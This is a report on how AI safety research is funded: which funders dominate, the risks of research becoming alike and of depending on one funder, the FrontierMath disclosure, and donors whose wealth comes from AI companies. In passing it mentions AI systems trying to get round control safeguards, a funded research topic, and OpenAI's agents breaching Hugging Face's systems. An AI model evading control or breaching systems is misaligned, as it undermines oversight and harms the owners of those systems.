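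Timaeus later merged with Resolution. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a Manifund fundraising post, treats Manifund's early grant like shares in a start-up and calculates that they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total. But this calculation values research by how much another funder later paid for it. Manifund's grant would look much better if Coefficient had given Resolution twice as much, even if nobody had learned any more about AI.

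Several funders also count the same organization among their successes. Coefficient funded MATS, where Hubinger mentored Hoogland, and later funded Resolution. Manifund funded Timaeus first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund then gave it $500,000. Each funder can fairly say it helped, but adding up their claims would count Resolution's results several times.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its judgments across more people. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders evaluated applications for Jaan Tallinn in main, fairness and freedom tracks. The fund says recommenders enter their evaluations into a simulation of the grants, discuss them and update their views. Funders decide how much to rely on each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

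Lightcone Commons developed from the same system. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, describes a plan to grant about $20 million in the first round, which has now finished. According to its *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*, evaluators can recommend any organization, even one that hasn't applied, and donors who like the same project split the cost. Donors can also see records of past recommendations, which should help them learn whose judgment to trust.

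Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors allocate through them. This gives them a financial reason to find projects donors will support, but they earn nothing extra for helping a grantee afterwards. Venture capitalists have a financial reason to do both because they own shares in the companies they fund.

None of these funders has compared its grantees' research with that of similar organizations backed by hands-on funders. The lighter approach makes some things easier to check, because Manifund publishes its grants and the reasons for them before anyone knows which will succeed. Richardson used that record to review a grant for a 2024 survey of AI safety research. The survey received about half as much approval on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's edition, one of the regrantors who funded it had doubts about the grant, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared.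 Richardson still thought the grant was worth making.

### How reliable the record is

These cases are reasonable evidence that AI safety funders can affect whether and when an organization starts and how large it becomes, but very weak evidence that hands-on involvement improves research. Most describe a grant or a new plan, and hardly any compare the resulting work with what the same people would have done otherwise.

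Funders or their grantees also chose most of the examples. Suppose a funder advises 200 grantees, and 5% of them would do outstanding work with or without advice. The funder could truthfully publish ten success stories, each including a real conversation in which a grantmaker made a good suggestion, even though its advice had no effect.

Some of the people giving these accounts also have an interest in them. The 80,000 Hours grantmaking guide discloses that Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and that the guide's writer used to work at Coefficient. Hazell, who was trying to recruit grantmakers, says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish. That may be true, especially in policy, but outsiders can't examine those successes and so can't give them much weight.

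Funders rarely publish their failures in enough detail for anyone to learn from them. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants for poor research that had discredited a promising approach, but its guide doesn't name the projects. The guide also describes grantmakers who tried to tell grantees they were doing badly, but the grantees were still shocked when their funding ended. In those cases the mentoring failed to get even this basic feedback across, and the grantmakers found out too late to fix it.

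## Whether shared funders make research more alike

Advice from a shared funder can make each organization a little better but also make organizations more alike. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will fail together. The risk is greatest where one funder supports much of a field, as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety. Funders can miss this risk because they usually judge their help by its effect on the organization they helped, not on the field as a whole.

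Funders can make research more alike by choosing similar people, by giving all their grantees the same advice, or by publishing lists of topics that applicants write toward. Only the advice and the lists are forms of involvement. A funder that never contacts its grantees can still fill a field with people from one training program. "Spray and pray" investors, for example, gave companies little advice but still shifted innovation toward technologies that could be tested quickly and cheaply.

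The remedy also depends on the cause. A funder that chooses people who are too similar needs to change its grantmakers or look for applicants in different places, but if its advice is making grantees more alike, it might do better to advise them less.

### What similarity costs

Suppose a funder supports ten projects that each take a different approach to the same problem. Each has a 10% chance of solving it, independent of the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

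Now suppose the funder steers the projects toward the approaches it finds most promising. Each project's chance of success rises from 10% to 13%, but only five approaches remain, with two projects on each. If projects that share an approach always succeed or fail together, the funder effectively has five attempts instead of ten, and the chance of at least one success falls to 50% (1 − 0.87⁵). To get back to 65%, steering would have to raise each project's chance to 19%, the chance that at least one of two independent projects succeeds at 10% each.

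The funder might not notice the loss, because the average number of successful projects rises from 1 to 1.3 and its grantees seem to be doing 30% better. But the successes now come in pairs, and half the time there are none.

Much depends on the assumption that projects sharing an approach succeed or fail together. One team can succeed where another fails with the same idea because it does the work better. Suppose an approach is sound 26% of the time, and each team has a 50% chance of making a sound approach work. Each project still has a 13% chance of success, but if the approach is sound, two teams now have a chance to make it work.

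| Case | Distinct approaches | Chance for each project | Average successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 65% |
| Steering, and projects sharing an approach succeed or fail together | 5 | 13% | 1.3 | 50% |
| Steering, and each team has an even chance with a sound approach | 5 | 13% | 1.3 | 66% |
| Steering, and results are unrelated even within an approach | 5 | 13% | 1.3 | 75% |

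Steering by funders therefore does the most harm when the main doubt is whether an approach can work at all. If the main doubt is whether a particular team can carry it out, steering does less harm and may help.

Concentrating funding on one approach makes sense when that approach is clearly better. One project with an 80% chance of success is a better use of a funder's whole budget than ten projects with a 10% chance each. Concentration also makes sense when an approach needs scale, because ten small teams working separately can't run an experiment that would take all ten of their budgets. Some duplication is useful too, since a second team can catch the first one's errors.

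The example also assumes that researchers would choose different approaches if funders left them alone. They might not, because they read the same papers, use the same tools and apply for the same jobs. If ten teams would have settled on four approaches by themselves, a funder that persuaded them to try eight would make their research less alike.

### Start-ups that share an investor

Venture capitalists often advise several companies that do similar work. The share of start-ups with an investor who also backs another company in their industry rose from less than 10% in 1995 to more than 50% in 2018, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (2024). Such an investor can carry ideas from one company to another.

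Companies don't always benefit from sharing an investor. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied 147 American start-ups with venture capital that were developing devices for minimally invasive surgery. They counted the devices each company got approved by regulators, about one every two years on average. Sharing an investor with one rival was associated with 30% fewer newly approved devices in a given year.

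Pahnke and colleagues think investors pass what they learn from one company to another they favor. One interviewee described investors as "reselling what they've learned from other companies to the new company." The effect of sharing an investor depended on distance. Companies always farther than their rivals from the shared investor introduced 56% fewer products, while companies always nearer introduced 21% more. Nearby companies probably talk to the investor more often, so they may receive more information than they lose.

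This evidence is weaker than the airline study's, because no outside event decided which companies shared an investor. When Pahnke and colleagues compared matched companies before and after they got venture capital, the result was in the same direction but significant only at the 10% level. Their main model also assumes that the first shared rival matters far more than later ones. When they used a simple count of these rivals instead, the relationship was no longer significant.

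The order in which an investor backs rivals seems to matter too. Leccese (2025), in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, examined 33,796 technology start-ups that raised their first venture capital between 2008 and 2019. Leccese used software to compare their business descriptions and sort them into about 200 narrow niches, then treated companies in the same niche as possible rivals. In an average year, a start-up had a 25% chance of raising money. Compared with start-ups that shared no investor with a rival:

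- A company that an investor had backed first became about 11 percentage points less likely to raise money in a given year once the investor also backed a rival.
- A rival that joined the portfolio later became about 4 points more likely to raise money.
- When the investor backed two rivals in the same year, both became about 5 points more likely to raise money.

Leccese's explanation combines selection and treatment. An investor learns about a niche by backing a first company there, so tends to choose a better one next, and then gives the better company more support. To separate the two effects, Leccese compared each company with itself over time and used investors' habit of backing rivals in other niches to predict whether they would do so again. Leccese considers the results strong evidence that outcomes differ, but not definitive estimates of cause and effect.

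An investor in two rivals may also let one fall behind. Li, Liu and Taylor found that 39% of the pharmaceutical start-ups they studied shared an investor with a close competitor. After a competitor made progress on a closely related drug, a start-up that shared its investor was less likely to advance its own project or get more venture capital. This happened only in limited circumstances, such as markets with few competitors. Stopping one project does little harm if both drugs work in the same way and would fail for the same reason, but patients lose a chance of a treatment if the drugs are separate attempts at the same disease.

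Other research finds that companies gain from sharing an investor. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) studied the effects of legal changes, introduced at different times, that let investors avoid liability for holding stakes in conflicting businesses. After the changes, investors backed more companies in the same industry and sat on more of their boards. Those companies raised more money, failed less often and had more successful exits. The benefits came mainly through directors who also sat on other start-ups' boards, which suggests that useful information passed between companies. Leccese also cites work by Gonzalez-Uribe, which found that companies' exchanges with others in a portfolio rose by about 60% after they joined it.

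These findings can be reconciled, because an investor's knowledge of one company seems to help another most when the two aren't direct rivals. Eldar and Grennan used broad industries, where two companies might share a supplier or a technique without competing for customers. Leccese found that the first company was harmed more when the second was in the same narrow niche than when it was only in the same general area of technology.

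AI safety organizations compete less than companies do. They rarely sell rival products, and the public may benefit sooner if one organization learns early about another's result. But they still compete for staff, credit and grants. Pahnke and colleagues argue that start-ups become more guarded once they realize an investor also backs a rival. Researchers might do the same if they thought a grantmaker would repeat their unpublished ideas to other grantees, and the grantmaker's advice would then be based on worse information.

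These studies measured funding, survival and new products, but not whether companies' products became more alike. Shared information could make products either more or less similar. A grantmaker who knows that one lab's method is going well might encourage four others to adopt it, or might tell them that it is already being tried so that they try something else. How a funder uses its knowledge probably affects the diversity of research more than how much it knows.

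### Topics on a list

Published lists of research areas are the easiest form of steering to examine because anyone can read them. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million over five months and described 21 research areas. It gave priority to applications within these areas but expected to fund some work outside them.

It also starred eight areas that it was especially eager to fund, including tests of whether developers could keep control of AI systems trying to get round their safeguards. It put a dagger beside three others to show that proposals would face a high bar: new designs for more transparent language models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new research agendas for aligning AI far more capable than people. It advised people considering more than one area to avoid these three.

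The daggers could discourage work that would add most to the range of approaches. In the same document, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would still work on AI far beyond human level. In the ten-project example, variety is better when the main doubt is whether the approaches can work at all, as it is here.

There are reasonable arguments for setting a higher bar for new research agendas. They are hard to judge, and most will probably fail. A funder that set the same bar for every topic might receive hundreds of vague plans and have less time for the good ones. If a new agenda has a 1% chance of success and an established one has 10%, replacing the established agenda with the new one adds variety but lowers the chance that anything works.

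Open Philanthropy also wrote that the list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew, that it didn't claim these were objectively the most important ones, and that its priorities would probably change. This bias makes some sense for a funder that steers research, because it can judge familiar work better. But if several funders hire people who know the same areas, they will all publish similar lists, and none will be well placed to notice what is missing.

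A funder's list of topics can also lead researchers in different directions. One area of the call covered ways of finding the concepts that an AI model represents internally, with a focus on moving beyond sparse autoencoders. These break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. They were then the most widely studied method for finding such concepts, so researchers who followed this advice would have made the field more varied. The call also encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics before, so it could have brought in new kinds of researcher even while it narrowed what they worked on.

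It is uncertain how much funders' topic lists change researchers' plans. If the lists mostly attract people who already work close to the topics, as Myers found at the NIH, they help a funder choose among existing plans rather than steer research. Applicants with no other source of money have more reason to rewrite their plans to fit. The Air Force's experience suggests that broad topics carry less risk than narrow ones. Open Philanthropy's 21 areas range from broad problems, such as AI systems that trick the people rating them, to particular techniques.

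Project Tailwind steers founders less, since they can pitch ideas that aren't on its list. But Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, and doesn't expect to answer every submission. A founder with an unusual idea therefore has to make the connection to those risks obvious, while Coefficient presumably already sees it for ideas on the list.

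### Similar grantmakers, similar researchers

Grantmakers may also prefer people who resemble them. In 2025 the executive director of an AI policy advocacy group reviewed the public profiles of grantmaking staff at five large AI safety funders. The director found one person with clear experience of political advocacy and 15 with backgrounds mainly in research. After giving partial credit to people with some experience of either, the director estimated that the funders had the equivalent of 19 researchers and five advocates. The director had also estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that grantmakers were funding the kind of work they knew.

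The director had a stake in this argument because Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund the group. The count also depends on judgments about who qualifies as an expert. For example, someone with two to four years of advocacy counted as half an expert, and someone with about a year counted as 15% of one. The similar ratios among grantmakers and grantees also don't show that one caused the other. Funders may have received fewer good proposals for advocacy, or had sound reasons to think research would do more good.

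The funders saw a draft of the criticism before publication, and several of them corrected factual errors. One grant manager replied that public complaints like this could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview Philanthropy advertised for an AI policy expert that June. These steps suggest that the funders saw a gap in their expertise, but the director thought they were too small and too late, and that nobody had answered the main objection.

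The critique concerns the balance between research and advocacy, so it doesn't show that funders make research more alike. The same mechanism could still apply within research. A grantmaker who has worked on one method can more easily see the promise in a proposal to extend it than in a proposal that starts from a different field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a related danger in 2016, warning that its approach could leave many decisions to an insulated group of people who reinforced one another's views.

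Training programs may pass these preferences on to new researchers. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by someone who helps run MATS, explains a donation to a fellowship that brings in ideas from fields such as biology and social science. It argues that MATS is far from ideal for training people who connect exploratory theory with experiments and who sometimes start new lines of research. These people need one or two years to develop, but MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. MATS also chooses participants to fit established mentors, so their first project is likely to extend a senior researcher's existing work.

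This helps beginners, who get expert supervision on a question that is probably worth asking, but it also gives whoever chooses the mentors a strong influence on what the next group of researchers will study. MATS recognized this. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes plans to reduce the dominance of interpretability (research into how AI models work internally), support mentors in AI governance and create an advisory board to help select mentors. A central program can correct an imbalance that no single mentor could, but it could also make the imbalance worse if the board's members all admired the same work.

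The projects that training programs list are one way to check how varied this training is. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which Garg published in December 2026, classifies by theme the projects and mentors' research streams publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg takes the lists to show which themes the field is betting on when it trains new researchers.

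However, counting themes is only a rough measure of similarity. Two interpretability projects might use unrelated methods and fail for different reasons, while two projects with different labels might both assume that an AI model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The ten-project example depends on shared reasons for failure, which theme labels don't capture. Lists of projects also show only what mentors offered, not what fellows finished. Even a heavy concentration on one theme wouldn't show that funders caused it, because mentors choose projects for their own reasons and fellows want skills that employers value.

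### Separating advice from selection

None of the evidence from AI safety isolates the effect of funders' involvement on how similar research becomes. The studies of shared investors come closer to isolating an effect, but that effect is on companies' success rather than their similarity. Hands-on funders could plausibly make AI safety research more alike, but it is about as plausible that they mostly fund people who were already alike.

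Funders could find out more from documents they already have. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the strongest then wrote full proposals. The funder could use software to measure how similar applicants' work was at each stage, much as Leccese did with business descriptions:

- If successful applicants' earlier papers were already more alike than those of unsuccessful ones, the funder was choosing similar people.
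- If expressions of interest were more alike than the same applicants' earlier papers, the list may have drawn them together.
- If full proposals were more alike than the same applicants' expressions of interest, the funder's comments may have had that effect.

A popular new idea could also make everyone's work become more alike, so the funder would need to compare these changes with changes among researchers who never applied. It would also have to check that full proposals didn't look alike just because they answered the same questions about budgets and timelines.

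An experiment would give a clearer answer. A funder could take several pairs of topics it is undecided between, toss a coin to choose which topic in each pair to star, and count how many more proposals the starred topics attract. It could then read those applicants' earlier work to see how many had changed direction and how many had been planning to study the topic anyway.

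## Dependence on a single funder

A researcher with only one possible funder may have to work on a starred topic or follow an adviser's suggestion, because they can't apply elsewhere.

An organization can depend on a funder's judgement as well as its money, if staff follow advice because the funder gave it and not because it convinced them. It can also lose editorial independence by softening, delaying or dropping findings that the funder might dislike.

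Hands-on help can make an organization more financially dependent by helping it grow. Suppose a lab spends $4 million a year, half of it from one funder. The funder encourages the lab to expand to $10 million and pays for the whole expansion, so the funder's share rises from 50% to 80%. If the funder then leaves, the lab has to cut $8 million of work, compared with $2 million before the expansion. Active grantmaking carries a similar risk, because other funders may not want to support a project that one funder designed.

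Frequent advice from a funder can make staff less likely to form their own views or ask anyone else. It also means the funder sees results while the researchers are still deciding how to present them. Even if the funder doesn't ask for changes, a researcher who knows that the funder favors a method may describe its failures more gently.

Introductions to other funders are the exception, since they can directly reduce financial dependence. BlueDot, for example, offers to introduce its seed grantees to Coefficient and Longview. But a second funder that gives mainly because it trusts the first may leave when the first does. The study of directors' deaths suggests that such help can also depend on one person's contacts, which a successor doesn't inherit.

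### How concentrated the funding is

The annual figures that Manifund collected from funders give a rough idea of the concentration.

| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total from listed funders | $566m | $1,852m |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Next largest funder's share | 11% | 13% |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The last row is 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. Ten funders of equal size would score 10, and a single funder would score 1. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of about two funders in 2025 and will have about three in 2026.

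The improvement depends on the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million, which may not arrive this year. If it slipped into 2027, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would be 62%. The table also groups money by funder rather than by donor, so it doesn't show that Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

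Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covered $2.8 billion at its launch in August 2026, and by November 1 the total had reached $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. Trace is useful for looking up who has funded an organization, but calculating each funder's precise share from it would be misleading, because Manifund fills in unreported grants with its own guesses and mostly relies on AI to label causes. For example, Trace credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with $47 million, but only 9% of that is itemized.

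An October 2026 tally by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of groups that warn about catastrophic risks from AI, attributes a similar share to Coefficient, about 71% of $2.9 billion. The tally mixes past grants with projected ones, so it doesn't measure the share in any particular year. Fortune (2025) described an earlier Weiss-Blatt count of more than $1 billion, in which Open Philanthropy was also by far the largest donor. These sources use overlapping grant records, so they only partly corroborate each other. Still, it's reasonable to conclude that Coefficient provided around 70% of the money in 2025 and will provide more than half in 2026.

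Individual organizations can depend on one funder much more than the field as a whole does. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient gave about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts. The list leaves out small donations and income from contracts, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower. Coefficient's latest general grant, in October 2026, was $22.7 million, about ten times as much as all the other listed donors combined have given Epoch since 2023.

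Coefficient Giving agrees that its large share of funding is a problem. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Each dollar these grantees raise elsewhere lets them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

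Most of the field can't currently meet this target. If every grantee had taken no more than half of its 2025 income from Coefficient, Coefficient could have given at most $157 million, the total from all the other listed funders, instead of $409 million. In 2026 the limit would be about $850 million, much closer to the $1 billion Coefficient plans to give. The target is probably more realistic for well-known organizations than for new ones.

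Judgement is concentrated too, because some donors and funds rely on the same advisers and evaluators. Coefficient Giving advised more than 20 individual donors to AI safety in 2025 and has since been expanding its advisory work. The smaller funds also share people. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and Caleb Parikh advises it, and both are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. An applicant who fails to convince one of them at one fund may be assessed by the same person at the other.

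Independent judgement has been useful in at least one case. Coefficient acknowledges that it was slow to recognize that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting such work. Coefficient also estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It published this estimate while trying to attract donors, so the number deserves some skepticism, but it is still an admission that one donor's preferences leave good projects unfunded.

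### When the money stopped

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By that September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. On November 10, as the exchange was collapsing, the whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

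Organizations that had relied on those promises to hire staff or sign leases all needed another funder at the same time. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, invited applications from affected grantees, but the collapse also made it more cautious, and it paused most of its new commitments in AI safety and related areas while it assessed the consequences.

Grantees could also lose money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

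Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 was more orderly and much smaller. That June, the foundation announced that it would stop funding several areas, including wild animal welfare and the possible moral status of digital minds. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, also lost the foundation's support and turned to the public for donations.

Good Ventures was still rich, and Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend projects in these areas to other donors. But even staff who had advised a grantee for years couldn't guarantee its funding, because Good Ventures made the final decision. A good relationship with a grantmaker therefore protects a grantee less than it might seem to.

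Other funders have taken up some of the work. Macroscopic now names AI welfare as a priority, and Longview created a private fund for digital minds, although Manifund found that the fund no longer has a working public page. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative, says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, has supplied many of AI safety's donors.

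Neither funder left because its grantees' research was poor. Close involvement with grantees did not cause the damage either, since the Future Fund had let outside regrantors make many of its decisions. Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI safety projects that closed after either event, or an estimate of how much research they would have produced, so the two cases illustrate the danger but do not show how large it is.

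In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to an individual researcher, John Wentworth, whom it had funded before, after he made public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF." A funder is entitled to choose whom it supports, and this decision wasn't about a research finding. But other grantees can see that what they say in public may cost them money, and a grantee with no other funder has more reason to be careful.

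### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

Epoch's work for OpenAI shows how a funder can affect an organization's independence without being its main source of money. In November 2024, Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't disclose this until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

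OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch withheld the solutions to 50 problems for independent testing and had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

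There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated or changed the benchmark to suit its models. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. The gap might come from differences in the model version, the computing power used or the exact set of problems. Epoch published a result that embarrassed its client, which suggests it kept some independence.

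Outsiders became less able to judge the results. People trust a high score on an independent test more than the same score on a test that the developer paid for and could see beforehand. The mathematicians also lost the chance to refuse.

Epoch AI has since adopted a stricter policy and now commits to disclosing any industry sponsorship of its research and any agreements giving companies access to its data. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It still works with OpenAI, which appears twice among its 2026 engagements.

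By the usual measures, Epoch diversified its income by contracting with OpenAI. But an organization that works for AI companies to rely less on a philanthropist may become less independent in the work where its independence matters most.

### Donors whose wealth is in AI companies

New donors could make AI safety much less reliant on Coefficient, and many of them will probably come from AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three main sources of charitable money:

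- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price on November 23, they were worth about $74 billion.
- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, which Anthropic will match with about $53 billion more. These figures assume a price of $95 a share.
- The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The pledges are not legally binding.

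Little of this money is available yet. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, or until mid-May 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait up to a year to sell some of their shares. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable for its grants, and it may not fund much safety research outside Anthropic. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic said that much of its safety work will continue inside the company and named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of the fund.

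In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company now expects to list in the first half of that year. It has also lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because they showed less interest than it had hoped. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of the company, so its stake would be worth about $39 billion less at the new target.

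If a grantee's five donors all hold Anthropic shares, one fall in the share price could make all five give less, so having several donors protects the grantee less than it seems to. Between November 19 and 23, the estimated value of the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and matching shares fell from $156 billion to $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is more than six times what Manifund expects all the listed funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

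Such a fall wouldn't necessarily reduce grants. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million for 2026 is a tiny part of its wealth, so it could lose half its value and still give as much. If donors spent 1% of $144 billion on AI safety each year, they would give $1.4 billion. After a 50% crash, the same percentage would be $0.7 billion, still more than the listed funders' total for 2025. The danger is greatest for organizations that expand quickly while share prices are high.

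One argument for funding safety research with AI wealth is that this wealth may be most plentiful when the research is most urgent. Epoch gives this reason for keeping part of its diversified portfolio in AI and semiconductor stocks. If AI advances quickly, the stocks should rise and Epoch will have more to spend. But a company's share price also depends on factors unrelated to AI risk. On November 23, Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4% while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by about 6%. If AI stocks fell, an organization that held them and also relied on donors from AI companies would have less in reserve just as those donors cut back.

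The other problem is that these donors have a financial interest in what safety researchers find. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which gets money from Coefficient and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Donors with shares in a company would lose money if such an investigation reduced its value. Most donors would never try to influence an investigation, but a researcher might still hesitate before asking them to renew a grant.

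Some funders have tried to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, which also rules out many of the richest new donors. Pollard reports that Tuna and Moskovitz, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that by default it and Good Ventures would give their equity in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy independent of those companies' fortunes. These measures address the motive to protect a company's value, but a charity that holds the shares still gains or loses money as their price changes.

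### Whether varied income makes nonprofits more stable

Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. An organization with one donor and an organization with four equal donors would both lose 10% of their income on average. But the first would lose all its income if its donor left, while the second would lose a quarter for each donor that left.

| Donors | Chance of losing any income | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing everything |
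|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Four, leaving independently | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Four, with a 5% chance of a crash that makes all of them leave | 23% | 6% | 5% |

In the last row, each donor still has a 10% chance of leaving overall, and about half of that comes from the crash. Having four independent donors almost eliminates the risk of losing all funding but makes small losses more frequent. When donors share a risk, most of that protection against losing all funding is lost, no matter how many donors there are.

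Nonprofits with more varied income tend to be in slightly better financial health. Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis, *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health*, combined 296 estimates from 40 studies and found a small but statistically significant relationship. A second meta-analysis, by Lu, Lin and Wang, examined the ability to grow and the risk of financial trouble separately, and also found only small effects.

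Part of the reason may be that maintaining varied income takes a lot of work. Each funder has its own application form, reports and preferences, and a director who deals with eight of them has less time for research. Concentrated income can also help an organization expand. Chikoto and Neely found in 2014 that nonprofits with more concentrated income tended to increase their total revenue faster. An organization that wants to grow quickly may therefore need different funding from one that wants to survive a shock.

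These studies are only loosely relevant to AI safety, because most of them measure variety by type of income, such as donations, government grants and fees. A lab with ten independent philanthropists would count as less varied than one with a single philanthropist and a single government contract. Most of the results are also correlations. Well-run nonprofits attract funders more easily, so varied income may be a result of an organization's good health as well as a cause of it.

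AI safety organizations also worry less about their average financial health than about the rare year when a dominant funder disappears. A small average effect could hide a large benefit in that year. The research supports having several funders as insurance, but not the idea that every extra funder makes an organization noticeably stronger.

### What could reduce dependence

Long, unrestricted grants have the most evidence behind them, although none of it comes from a randomized trial. MacKenzie Scott's recipients built up larger reserves than similar nonprofits, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's scientists did well with five-year appointments and time to wind down. A grantee with three years of guaranteed money can disagree with its funder in the first year without worrying about next month's salaries. But a long grant mostly postpones financial dependence unless the organization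 saves some of the money or finds other donors before it ends.

Advance notice that a funder is leaving is easy to give and plainly useful, but nobody seems to have tested how much is enough. Funders' timetables give some idea. Coefficient promises decisions on its open capacity-building call within three months. The Transformative AI Fund aims for six to eight weeks but warns of longer delays. Schmidt Sciences closed two AI safety calls in May 2026 and had announced no awards by November 1. A grantee with three months' notice might therefore run out of money before any new funder replied, while a year would allow time for several applications and a few rejections.

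The Long-Term Future Fund's closure in August 2026 is a reasonable model of how a funder can close. It had about $3.7 million left and set aside around $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which also took over its open applications. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Applicants had to wait for new evaluators but did not have to reapply.

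A funder could also have one person advise a grantee and another decide on its next grant. This should help most with dependence of judgement, because grantees could reject advice or admit that a project had failed with less risk to their income. The evidence is indirect, because founders in the start-up trials benefited even though their advisers had little or no control over money, but no trial compared the same advisers with and without that control. Grantees would probably be as guarded as before if the adviser discussed them with the decision-maker every week.

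Moving grant decisions to another organization only partly reduces dependence on a single funder. In September 2026, Coefficient handed BlueDot its grants for people changing careers, along with money to support them. Applicants now depend less on Coefficient's judgement because different people make the decisions, but Coefficient is also a major donor to BlueDot. If Coefficient stopped giving, BlueDot's funding for these grants could shrink too.

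Co-funding addresses financial dependence most directly, and the research on varied income gives it modest support. How well it works depends largely on the terms. Suppose an organization gets $1 million from Coefficient and $1 million from others, and insists that Coefficient provide no more than half. If the other donors cut their support by $400,000, the organization must also give up $400,000 from Coefficient, for a total loss of $800,000. Formal matches are a good way to attract other funders, but they can carry the same risk. Jaan Tallinn's planned $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons depended on other funders providing another $10 million. A safer agreement would let the main funder temporarily exceed its limit when another donor leaves.

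None of these remedies by itself protects what an organization publishes. The FrontierMath case suggests adding contract clauses that guarantee the right to publish and to disclose who paid. No study has tested whether such clauses change what researchers write, but outsiders can at least check whether an organization disclosed a funder on time, while they can't check whether a funder kept a private promise not to interfere.

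## What carries over to alignment funders

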